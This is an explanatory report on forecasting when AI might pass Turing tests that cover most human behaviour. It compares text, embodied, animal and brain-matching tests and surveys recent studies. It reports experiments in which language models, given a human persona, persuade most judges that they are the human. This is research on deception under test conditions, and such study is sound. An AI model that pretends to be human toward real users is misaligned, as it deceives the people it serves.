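# How long, and how many research breakthroughs, until AI passes Turing tests that cover most human behaviour

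## What exactly is being forecast?

The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, then must say which is the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing published the idea in 1950, and for nearly seventy years no program convincingly passed. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, changed that within a few years. They now do well in short text versions of the test, according to the summary in *Who are you?* (2026) by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues.

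Typing is a small part of what people do. They also speak, recognise faces, guess at each other's feelings and use their hands. Researchers have therefore proposed broader Turing-style tests, some of which require the machine's inner workings to resemble brain activity. Estimates of how far machines are from passing are hard to compare, largely because forecasters have different tests, machines and units in mind.

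### Turing's game and Turing's prediction

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The answers are typewritten so that voices don't reveal who is who. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In the version now used, a human and a machine each try to convince the judge that they are the human. In a simpler two-party test, the judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a human or a machine.

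In Turing's original game, the machine does well if interrogators err about it as often as they err about the man. Turing set no numerical pass mark. The 70% figure that people usually quote comes from a later passage, where he predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this is a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and is not part of the test's criterion.

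The two levels differ in win rate, the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A judge who cannot tell the players apart is guessing, which gives a win rate of 50%. Turing's prediction needs only 30%, so a machine could fulfil it while judges were still right 70% of the time. A report that a system "passed" could refer to either level. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) noted that the storage half of the prediction had come true, but that the best conversational program had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators, short of even the 30% level.

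Turing may not have wanted anyone to run his test. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads it as a thought experiment, because Turing kept changing the conditions as his argument required. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) adds that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, treated the test as a definition of their goal and never considered running it. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, a line Gonçalves takes as rhetoric. Either way, Turing did not fix the rules, so forecasters have to specify them before they can predict a pass.

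Those rules include whose behaviour the machine must match. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that the test is statistical and so measures normal human behaviour, meaning what is average or typical in a particular society at a particular time. A machine that passes for a typical person might still fail to pass for a particular person among that person's friends. Wellyanto and colleagues have designed a game that sets this harder task.

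### The test, the system and the unit

A forecast of "ten years to go" means little unless the forecaster specifies the test, the kind of system that may take it, and the unit for measuring the remaining progress. Turing had to specify all three to make his own prediction, and his reasoning shows that they depend closely on one another.

Turing deliberately left the body out of his test. The interrogator may not see, touch or hear the players, because Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. His estimate of the storage a computer would need depended on leaving out pictures too. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the lower values and thought that most of the capacity was used to retain visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹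 binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man".

Turing found it harder to decide which systems to allow. He wanted to permit every kind of engineering technique but exclude people born in the usual way. Then he noticed that biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which nobody would call building a thinking machine. He therefore allowed only digital computers.

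Turing measured the remaining work in labour. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. That comes to roughly a billion digits, the same as the storage he thought sufficient. But he wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. One good idea would replace most of the sixty workers, so counting the ideas needed can give a very different picture of how much remains than counting the years.

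Modern versions of the test differ greatly in difficulty. Five minutes of text is the easiest case, since a language model can attempt it as it stands. A harder version appears in a question on Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts: "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Its criteria are reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. They require a system that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test, in which judges try to expose the machine and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The system therefore has to stay consistent for two hours and respond to any photograph or recording a judge sends.

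The same criteria also require the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions. Skill in conversation is weak evidence that a system can do this. The remaining requirements are two written examinations, one on general knowledge and one on programming problems of the kind set in job interviews. A single unified system must meet every requirement, so forecasters are estimating when the last one will be met.

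It is still an imperfect stand-in for a test of most human behaviour. Most people would fail the programming requirement. The robotics requirement covers only the finished car, so a machine could meet it with movements that no observer would mistake for a human's.

### What "brain-inspired" covers

The kind of system matters most when a forecast concerns "brain-inspired" AI, because the phrase covers a wide range of systems. In the loosest sense, it includes any network of artificial neurons, which are small mathematical units roughly based on nerve cells. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a number. The network learns by adjusting these weights. Every LLM is a network of this kind.

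Other designs borrow from the way brains learn or develop. One is Turing's child machine, a simple program that would be educated through rewards, punishments and instructions in language. Gonçalves says Turing modelled it on the low-energy cortex of a growing child. Some researchers follow the brain more closely and try to reproduce what particular circuits do. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio (2015), in *"Turing+" Questions*, sets a standard of this kind, requiring a model to match human physiology as well as human behaviour. Mind uploading goes further still, by transferring an individual's mind to a computer.

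Most current systems are brain-inspired only in the loose sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the standard recipe. Developers train a large transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs) to reduce its errors in predicting human-produced data, refine it in several further stages, and then freeze its parameters. After that, the model's conversations don't change its parameters, whereas people keep learning from theirs. The report mentions spiking neurons, which signal in brief pulses as nerve cells do, and neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate nervous tissue, only as speculative departures from present practice.

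Gonçalves draws a similar contrast, noting that transformers learn inefficiently and use a lot of power. Yet he concludes that they realise Turing's thought experiment, because they learn from experience instead of following a prepared script. So a system can share one important property with brains and lack several others. Turing called the fact that both computers and nervous systems use electricity a very superficial similarity, and advised looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

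The forecast depends heavily on how closely a model must resemble the brain to count as brain-inspired. If artificial neurons are enough, existing LLMs qualify, and present results can show whether they pass the text-only test. If the model must reproduce the brain's circuits, researchers first have to find out how those circuits work, which is a separate research programme with its own timetable. Forecasters treat mind uploading, at the far end of this range, as a different event. In October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 0.5% chance that it would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. That figure doesn't measure how useful it might be to copy the brain less closely.

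### Years, breakthroughs and generations

Forecasts in calendar years are the easiest to check, but they don't describe what has to happen in the meantime. Forecasting the number of breakthroughs needed comes closer to that. Here, a breakthrough is a new idea without which improvements to existing methods would not have produced a given ability. Any count of breakthroughs therefore depends on a judgement about what would have happened without each idea.

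Much progress also happens without breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so developers need about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same performance. They attribute this largely to many small changes that add up, and less to rare advances like the transformer.

The number of missing breakthroughs also depends on how finely a researcher divides the problem. Poggio calls intelligence "one word but many problems, not one but many Nobel prizes". He notes that recognising an object and recognising a face look like nearly the same task but involve rather distinct parts of the visual cortex. A researcher who lists these as two problems will count more missing breakthroughs than one who just lists "vision".

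A research generation is a larger unit, a cycle in which researchers find a dominant approach, develop it, and then replace or substantially extend it. The move from hand-written conversation programs such as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, to networks that learn from huge collections of text involved at least one such change, though historians could reasonably count several.

Genewein and colleagues draw a distinction close to this unit. They call an improvement an "evolution" of the current paradigm if a large research community is already pursuing it with frontier-scale models. Their examples include much longer working memory and continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning after release. A "paradigm shift" is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. They expect human-level AGI to require some of the evolutions,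 and they think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Even with these categories, people could disagree about whether a working method for continual learning would extend the present approach enough to open a new research generation.

The word "generation" has two other senses. It can mean a release of new models. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of humans and AI systems as judges in Turing tests, refers to GPT-4 and GPT-5 as two generations of OpenAI's models. They came out about two and a half years apart and belong to the same research generation. The word can also mean a generation of people, as when Genewein and colleagues write that AGI may come into reach "for our generation". "Two generations away" could therefore mean five years in the first sense or sixty in the second.

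There are published estimates in years and in breakthroughs, but we found no established count in research generations, even after a further search of preprints posted since June 2025. That search was narrow, so such a count may exist. Its absence would not be surprising, because researchers have no agreed rule for where one generation ends and the next begins.

### How to read a median forecast

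Most estimates in years are medians, the dates by which forecasters give the event a 50% chance of happening. On Metaculus, each participant answers a date question with a probability distribution over possible dates, and the site publishes a community median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

In October 2026, the median forecast for the general AI question, the one with the model car, was 8 November 2030, and the site showed a range of 26 March 2028 to October 2036 beside it. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) labels the ends of this range as the lower and upper quartiles, so the community gave a 25% chance to a date before late March 2028 and another 25% to a date after October 2036. Half of the probability lies outside the range, though people easily mistake its ends for the earliest and latest dates that anyone thinks possible.

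The range is also lopsided, extending about two and a half years before the median and almost six years after it, because delays can last decades while an early arrival cannot come much before the present. Very late dates shift an average more than a median. If five forecasters name 2028, 2029, 2030, 2040 and 2075, their median is 2030 but their average is about 2040. Manifold calls its headline figure for the general AI question, about 2036, the "expected" year. An expected value is an average, so part of the gap between 2036 and the Metaculus median may come from comparing an average with a median rather than from disagreement.

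A range can also reveal differences between tests that sound alike. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a Metaculus question, uses the terms of a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025 forecasters put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85%. A related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test then had a median of 10 May 2029 and an upper quartile in October 2033. The end of 2029 falls between those two dates, so the implied chance of a pass by then was between 50% and 75%, at least ten points lower than for the bet. Some of that gap may come from different people answering the two questions, and the rest from differences in the rules.

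## Which tests cover more of human behaviour than a text conversation?

Most broader Turing-style tests give the machine a body, or at least vision, and require it to act as well as talk. The Turing++ questions and the NeuroAI Turing test also compare the machine's internal activity with recordings from brains. The proposals also differ in their criteria for passing, and some don't specify any.

### Adding the body

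Around 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, which adds the physical abilities that Turing's test left out. The candidate is a robot that must hold a conversation and also deal with objects and people in the real world as a person would. People must be unable to tell it from a human by anything it does, but its internal workings don't matter. If someone mentions a cup, for example, the robot should be able to find it, pick it up and hand it over.

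Harnad later described a scale of Turing tests, which Mueller's *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* summarises as five levels: a limited task, conversation, sensing and moving, internal structure, and physical structure. The Total Turing Test is at the sensing and moving level, which Harnad considered the most useful because he thought a machine could pass a test of conversation alone by trickery. But the Total Turing Test also includes conversation, so a machine that can't pass Turing's test can't pass it either. Writing in 2008, when no program was close to passing the text version, Mueller worried that a harder test might be even less useful to researchers.

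Mueller's solution was to loosen other parts of the test. The machine could match a toddler or an animal instead of an adult, and the standard of likeness could vary too. Suppose people searching for a light hidden in one of several boxes usually find it, but sometimes look in the same box twice. A machine meets the standard of "competence" if it finds the light at least as well as a typical person. For "resemblance", it must also show typical human faults, such as rechecking boxes. For "verisimilitude", nobody should be able to pick out its results from a set of human results. The strictest standard, "distributional", requires the machine's results over many runs to vary in the same way as those of a sample of people.

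### A decathlon for a machine toddler

Mueller applied these ideas in the cognitive decathlon, which he helped to design for DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's programme on Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures aimed to develop agents that had bodies and could learn as people do. The decathlon's target was the abilities of a typical two-year-old, who can walk downstairs, catch a ball, find hidden objects and say at least 50 words. The agent would have a robotic body, or a simulated one in a photorealistic virtual world, with roughly 20 to 40 independent ways of moving.

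Simpson and Twardy's *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* lists 23 events in six groups: vision, search and navigation, manual control, knowledge, language, and simple motor control. Some events get harder in stages. In the simplest mimicry task, the agent copies an instructor's hand movements. In a later one, it watches the instructor press buttons to control a mechanical arm or a small vehicle, and can repeat the same presses. In the hardest, it sees only what the device does, so it has to infer the goal and find its own way of achieving it.

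Researchers compare the agent's results with what psychologists already know about people doing the same tasks, rather than having a judge question it. At first the agent only has to be competent, but later it must also reproduce well-established human trends. In one task, it has to visit several lights in a room by an efficient route. People typically choose routes about 5% longer than the shortest possible one, and the time they need grows in proportion to the number of stops. An exhaustive search for the best route soon becomes unmanageable as stops are added. An agent that visited every light would be competent, and researchers could tell from its routes and timing whether it was solving the problem in a humanlike way.

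Mueller wanted a single flexible system to do all of this. The plan therefore included longer challenge scenarios that small special-purpose programs couldn't complete, and "biovalidity" tests of how closely the agent's computations resembled those of a nervous system. Mueller (2010) recalls in *The Cognitive Decathlon* that DARPA cancelled the programme before anyone could carry out the plan. He later built many of the tasks in PEBL, a software package for psychology experiments. *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* presents the decathlon as a set of tasks for both people and artificial agents.

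Simpson and Twardy checked the decathlon's events against a standard theory of human intelligence that distinguishes ten broad abilities. They found little or nothing on reading and writing, arithmetic, reaction time, or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Some of these gaps exist because the target is a two-year-old, who can't read, but they still prevent the decathlon from standing in for most adult behaviour. An existing IQ test would not reliably fill the gaps. Simpson and Twardy cite a 960-line program that reached average human scores on several IQ tests by answering questions on arithmetic, logic and patterns.

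Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, who edited a 2016 issue of *AI Magazine* on alternatives to the Turing test, favoured separate contests for different abilities over a single test. *I-athlon*, by Adams, Banavar and Campbell, proposes a series of such contests. They would reward rational behaviour, whether or not it looks human, and give credit for gradual improvement, with automatic scoring as far as possible.

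In a related proposal from Google DeepMind, Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and measure each with tasks that developers have not seen. The result is a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses compared with people's. This is more informative than a single pass-or-fail result, but forecasters still have to decide how many faculties must reach the human level for a system to pass.

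### An artificial beaver

A broader test can also compare AI with animals. Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues in neuroscience and AI proposed an embodied Turing test for each animal species in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation, and it passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's.

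Animals can't answer questions, so these tests compare the machine with data on animal behaviour. Researchers can now track an animal's limbs in three-dimensional video, and for some species they have recorded much of the ethogram, the catalogue of everything the species does. Physics simulators with realistic muscles, tendons and paws would let them run many of the tests without building robots. Zador and colleagues want standard versions of each test so that research groups can compare results, but they don't specify how long to observe the machine or how far it may differ from the animal. Those two choices would largely determine how hard the tests are. A machine that built a convincing dam with movements no beaver makes would pass only if researchers measured just the dam.

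The plan is to work up through worms, flies, fish and rodents to primates, based on an argument about evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for over 500 million years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, according to an estimate Zador and colleagues quote from the roboticist Hans Moravec. They infer that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching animals. They also suggest that once a system faithfully reproduces one species, adapting it to others, even humans, may be straightforward. This is a conjecture, since nobody has yet built a system that could be adapted in this way. If it is wrong, an artificial beaver that behaves like a real one would be weak evidence about how soon machines will match people.

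### Questions about a street market

Unlike Zador's test, which covers only what the artificial animal does, the Turing++ questions also cover how a system produces its answers. Poggio and his co-author Ethan Meyers start with vision, using a photograph of a street market as their example. A system has to answer questions such as what and who is there, whether the people are friends or strangers, why they came and what they will do next. People can see at once that three shoppers are talking around a stroller, and can tell the trousers for sale from those people are wearing. They can also make up a plausible story, in which a mother and her parents are deciding where to have lunch. In 2016 Poggio and Meyers wrote that no computer program could do this.

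Humanlike answers are half of the assessment. For the other half, researchers would show the same pictures to people and monkeys, record their brain activity, and check how well the model's internal activity correlates with it. The model should also resemble human development, so some tests would involve babies. Poggio and Meyers set no threshold for any of these comparisons, and the list of questions is open-ended, so there is no point at which a system has passed.

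They considered face identification the question closest to being answered in full. Macaque monkeys have a network of patches in the visual cortex that respond to faces. Neurons in one patch respond to a particular face seen from a particular angle. In an intermediate patch, neurons that prefer one angle tend to respond to its mirror image as well. In a third, neurons respond to a particular individual from a wider range of angles. A model that identified faces as well as people do would still not fully answer the question if its stages behaved nothing like these patches.

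Poggio and Meyers set this requirement partly to rule out fakes. In principle, a program could look up human answers in a giant table of what people usually say. Checking the program's internal activity would reveal the table even if the answers were perfect.

### The NeuroAI Turing test and its pass mark

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model passes if it differs from individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another. Requiring an exact match would be unreasonable because no two brains respond in the same way. The same rule applies to behaviour, and a model of a whole organism has to pass on both brain activity and behaviour. The brain comparison uses the activity of whole populations of artificial neurons. In its notes to an interview with co-author Aran Nayebi, the podcast Brain Inspired distinguishes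 this activity from "mental representations" in the philosophical sense.

Suppose researchers show the same pictures to several monkeys and record from the same visual area in each. They use some of the pictures to fit a formula that predicts monkey B's responses from monkey A's. They then apply the formula to the remaining pictures and calculate how well its predictions correlate with B's recorded responses. Finally, they repeat the procedure with the model in place of monkey A.

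Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and this noise lowers every correlation. To correct for it, researchers split the repeated showings into two halves and measure how well the halves agree, which gives a reliability for the predictions and another for B's responses:

corrected score = raw correlation ÷ √(reliability of the predictions × reliability of B's responses)

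If the raw correlation is 0.64 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected score is 0.64 ÷ 0.8 = 0.80.

The pass mark compares two sets of distances. Let Xᵢ stand for the recordings from individual i, Xₘ for the model's activity, and M for the chosen measure of distance:

Δ(organism) = { M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) : i ≠ j }

Δ(model) = { M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) }

Δ(organism) is the set of distances between individuals, and Δ(model) is the set of distances from the model to each individual. A statistical test must find no significant difference between the two sets, meaning that its p-value is at least α, a threshold the researchers choose. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. The model's distances must also not be systematically larger than those between individuals, for example in their mean or median.

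In an invented example, four monkeys make six pairs. The distance between two monkeys is 1 minus the corrected score, averaged over both directions of prediction. The six distances are 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, with a mean of 0.19. Model A's distances from the four monkeys, measured the same way, are 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.23, with a mean of about 0.18. A rank-sum test, which checks whether the numbers in one set tend to be larger than those in the other, gives a p-value of about 0.61, so Model A passes with α at 0.05. Model B's distances are 0.31, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.40, all larger than any distance between monkeys. The p-value is about 0.01, so Model B fails.

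Small samples make the statistical condition very weak. With three monkeys, each set contains only three distances, and the lowest p-value a two-sided rank-sum test can give is 0.10. So no model could fail the condition at α = 0.05, however unlike a brain it was. Only the comparison of means or medians could exclude a model. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test too easy to pass. They recommend checking how agreement between animals changes as researchers add neurons, pictures and repetitions.

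The choice of pass mark also changes how much work seems to remain. Researchers have often compared models with a noise ceiling, the highest score that measurement noise allows. A model that scores 0.78 looks well short of a ceiling of 1.0. But if the pass mark is how well one monkey predicts another, and that score is only 0.80, the same model has almost passed. Feather and colleagues conclude that some classic object-recognition datasets are nearly exhausted and that the field needs harder ones.

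A model can predict individual brains better than other brains do, possibly because it has learned a kind of average that no single animal's brain matches. The result also depends on the distance measure used, and Feather and colleagues treat each measure as a separate NeuroAI Turing test. A claim that a model "passed" therefore needs to specify the brain area, the dataset and the measure.

### Why the tests don't form one ladder

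The table sets these designs beside Turing's original.

| Test | Senses | Body | Duration | Judges and their expertise | Do internals count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's text test | Text only | None | Five minutes in Turing's prediction | An average interrogator | No |
| Total Turing Test | Human senses | Robot | Open-ended | People, with no set expertise | No |
| Cognitive decathlon | Mainly vision, with verbal instructions | Robot or simulation | A series of short tasks | Researchers using data on people | In a separate assessment |
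| Separate contests | Vary by contest | Varies by contest | Varies by contest | Automatic scoring where possible in the I-athlon | Not in the I-athlon |
| Turing++ questions | Vision | None | Open-ended list of questions | Researchers using behavioural data and brain recordings | Yes, as does development |
| Embodied Turing test | Those of the species | Robot or simulated animal | Varies by behaviour | Researchers using data on animals | No |
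| NeuroAI Turing test | Depend on the experiment | Optional | Set by the recordings | A statistical test, set up by researchers | Yes |

Harnad's test is strictly harder than Turing's because it includes everything in Turing's. Most of the other tests don't include one another. An artificial beaver could pass its own test without being able to type, and a language model that fools every judge in a text conversation can't build a dam. A decathlon agent with the abilities of a two-year-old would fail Turing's test almost immediately, although it could do many things that a chatbot can't.

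A machine can also fail to pass as human by performing too well. Software that instantly finds the shortest route between the lights meets the decathlon's standard of competence, but it doesn't resemble a person. Feather and colleagues point out that researchers don't generally consider superhuman models brain-like, because their abilities make them easy to tell from people. For example, an AI can give itself away by discussing advanced science without stumbling over the jargon.

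Matching behaviour and matching the brain are also separate achievements. Feather and colleagues explain this with two functions, f, which turns an input into internal activity, and g, which turns that activity into behaviour. If a model and a person behave differently, they must differ in f, in g or in both, so a model of the whole organism can't pass the full NeuroAI test unless its behaviour is humanlike. But different combinations of f and g can produce the same behaviour, so a robot could pass the Total Turing Test and fail the NeuroAI test. A model of a single visual area could match the recordings from that area without behaving like any animal. Forecasters therefore can't assume that passing one of these tests is a step towards passing all the others.

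### Is imitation a good measure of intelligence?

Critics of the Turing test complain that a machine can imitate people through tricks, as ELIZA occasionally did in the 1960s, and that a machine with better than human abilities has to hide them to pass. The second complaint is harder to answer, because a machine that doesn't hide them fails for reasons that have little to do with a lack of intelligence.

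Harnad's design mainly addresses the complaint about tricks, since a stock reply can keep a conversation going but can't help a robot pick up a cup. A robot that was stronger or quicker than any human would still have to hold back to pass. Mueller avoids this problem by requiring only competence at first, so an agent isn't penalised for doing better than a toddler. He also gives reasons for copying human failings later. Artificial teammates, training opponents and programs that predict what people will do are more useful if they make the mistakes a person would make. Human errors may also be a sign that an agent works in a humanlike way.

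The Stroop effect illustrates this last reason. When the word "red" is printed in blue, people are slow to name the colour of the ink because reading the word interferes. Simpson and Twardy don't expect machines in general to share this weakness, but they report that a simple neural network did after more training on reading words than on naming colours. The network's error came from how it had learned, while a programmer who inserted deliberate mistakes would only have imitated it.

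Adams and colleagues largely accept the objection. They call the Turing test "deception based" and narrowly focused on language, and their I-athlon rewards rational behaviour instead. Machines are therefore not penalised for being better than people, but we can't tell from a high score whether a machine would pass for a person.

The Turing++ questions have a different purpose, which is to understand human intelligence in particular. An imitation that is accurate down to the neural circuits is evidence of that understanding. Poggio and Meyers concede that their approach probably won't produce the most effective AI programs in the short term, but they expect it to lead eventually to systems with human-level intelligence.

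Zador and colleagues respond to the familiar objection that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that modern planes aren't meant to fly as birds do. Engineers who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study how birds do it. This is a good reason to study animals when the goal is to match their abilities, but not a reason to prefer imitation for tasks such as computing prime numbers, where computers already do better than people.

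Feather and colleagues use the brain as a reference point because it is the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, though they allow that machines may surpass it. Their test is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Researchers might tune models to match recordings without making them more like brains in other respects. Feather and colleagues answer that researchers can use many different measures and datasets, and that scores on existing ones have often levelled off or fallen, which would be surprising if they were easy to manipulate. But this evidence shows only that high scores have been hard to reach. A model that reached them might still differ from the brain in ways nobody had measured.

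## Have AI systems already passed the text-only test?

There is a strong case that language models have passed the text-only test, the narrowest of those described so far. In five- and fifteen-minute games, untrained judges chose some models as the human at least as often as they chose the real person. The models needed instructions that gave them a human character to play. There is no good evidence on how they would do against expert judges or over several hours.

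### Five minutes with two strangers

The main evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen published in *PNAS* in May 2026 as a fuller version of their March 2025 preprint. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness the judge had to identify. Judges had two chats side by side on a screen that looked like a messaging app. After five minutes, or earlier if they were ready, they chose the human and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

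The three-party test is harder for a machine than the two-party test. In the two-party test, the judge has only a mental picture of how people talk to compare the hidden partner with, and can go wrong by calling almost everyone human. In the three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two hidden partners is human and can compare them directly. Jones and Bergen note that judges in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

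The language models played under one of two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as which psychology courses were running. The "persona" version also told the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. The table shows the win rates, including those from a later study with longer games.

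| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
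| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B had one only among Prolific workers, though its 45% among students was not significantly below chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half and was not significantly better than that of the 1960s program ELIZA in either group. Its average of 36% was still above the 30% in Turing's prediction, but it needed the persona to reach 50%.

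A win rate near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a weak chatbot, to check for this. Judges picked out the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they could usually tell a person from a weak machine.

In the fifteen-minute study, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games and could not finish early. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games, only marginally above chance after correction for multiple tests.

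The fall from 73% to 59% doesn't show that longer games help judges, because the model changed too. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, since it played Prolific workers with the persona both times. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the fall could easily be chance. Judges in the five-minute study did better against LLaMa in longer games, which is some other evidence that time helps. But in the fifteen-minute study, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

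### Why 73% is a stranger result than 50%

A perfect imitator would win only half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so its messages must have differed from people's in some way that made judges more likely to mistake it for the human. Reversing all of their verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each player with their own ideas of how people and AI systems behave, so a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The judges mostly made small talk (in 61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. A reserved young person who writes in slang is likely to seem human to judges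 who look for these things.

ELIZA occasionally won for a similar reason. Some judges picked it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. It won about as often as GPT-4o, a far more capable model whose instructions didn't give it a character to play.

A model that wins 73% of the time has arguably failed, since the test is supposed to check whether it is indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen agree "in one sense", but reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so if two people played against each other, one might well win more often. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act as an introverted 19-year-old. Their experiments did not include that comparison, though it would be simple to run.

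The reply works if the machine only has to pass for one person, because one unusually convincing person could also win 73% of games. But if the machine has to stand in for people in general, the reply doesn't work, because Mueller's "distributional" standard would count it as a failure if judges consistently picked the machine over the human.

### A test in Finnish and a test in groups

Jones and Bergen's participants played in English, the language in which models have the most training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Earlier research had found that majority Finns were hard to imitate even for second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland.

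In May 2026, 36 people completed the test online. Each sent written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers at the same time. They had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen had set their pass criterion in advance, using this score:

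identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Guessing gives a ratio of 0 on average, and a judge who is always right gives 1. The result was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or about 0.03, and the model passed because this was not significantly different from 0. That criterion is easy to meet with only 36 games. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about twice as often as wrong. The study is good evidence that Finnish judges don't identify the model nearly every time, but it was too small to rule out that they do moderately better than chance.

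Colloquial Finnish often misled the judges. They cited it in 23 of the 178 question rounds, always as a sign of a human, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders tended to get the local style wrong. But ChatGPT 5.2 could write colloquial Finnish, which the judges didn't expect. They did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

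Judges did better in a test that used group conversations. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Nobody knew how many of the four were human, and afterwards everyone, including the AI agents, had to name the humans. People scored 72% and the AI agents 47%.

These figures are hard to interpret because Di Maio and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. In one description, an answer is correct only if it names all the humans in the room and nobody else, so guessing would succeed one time in eight. But they also report that half of the participants whom people named as human were machines, which suggests that they scored each participant separately. If so, a judge who called everyone a machine would also have scored about 72%. People could still partly tell the difference,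 since they recognised about two-thirds of the humans.

The machines were also much weaker than those in the other studies. All 19 agents ran on four small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's, an obvious clue in a fast group chat. We can't infer from this result how a leading model with a well-chosen persona would do in a group.

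### Differences that people miss

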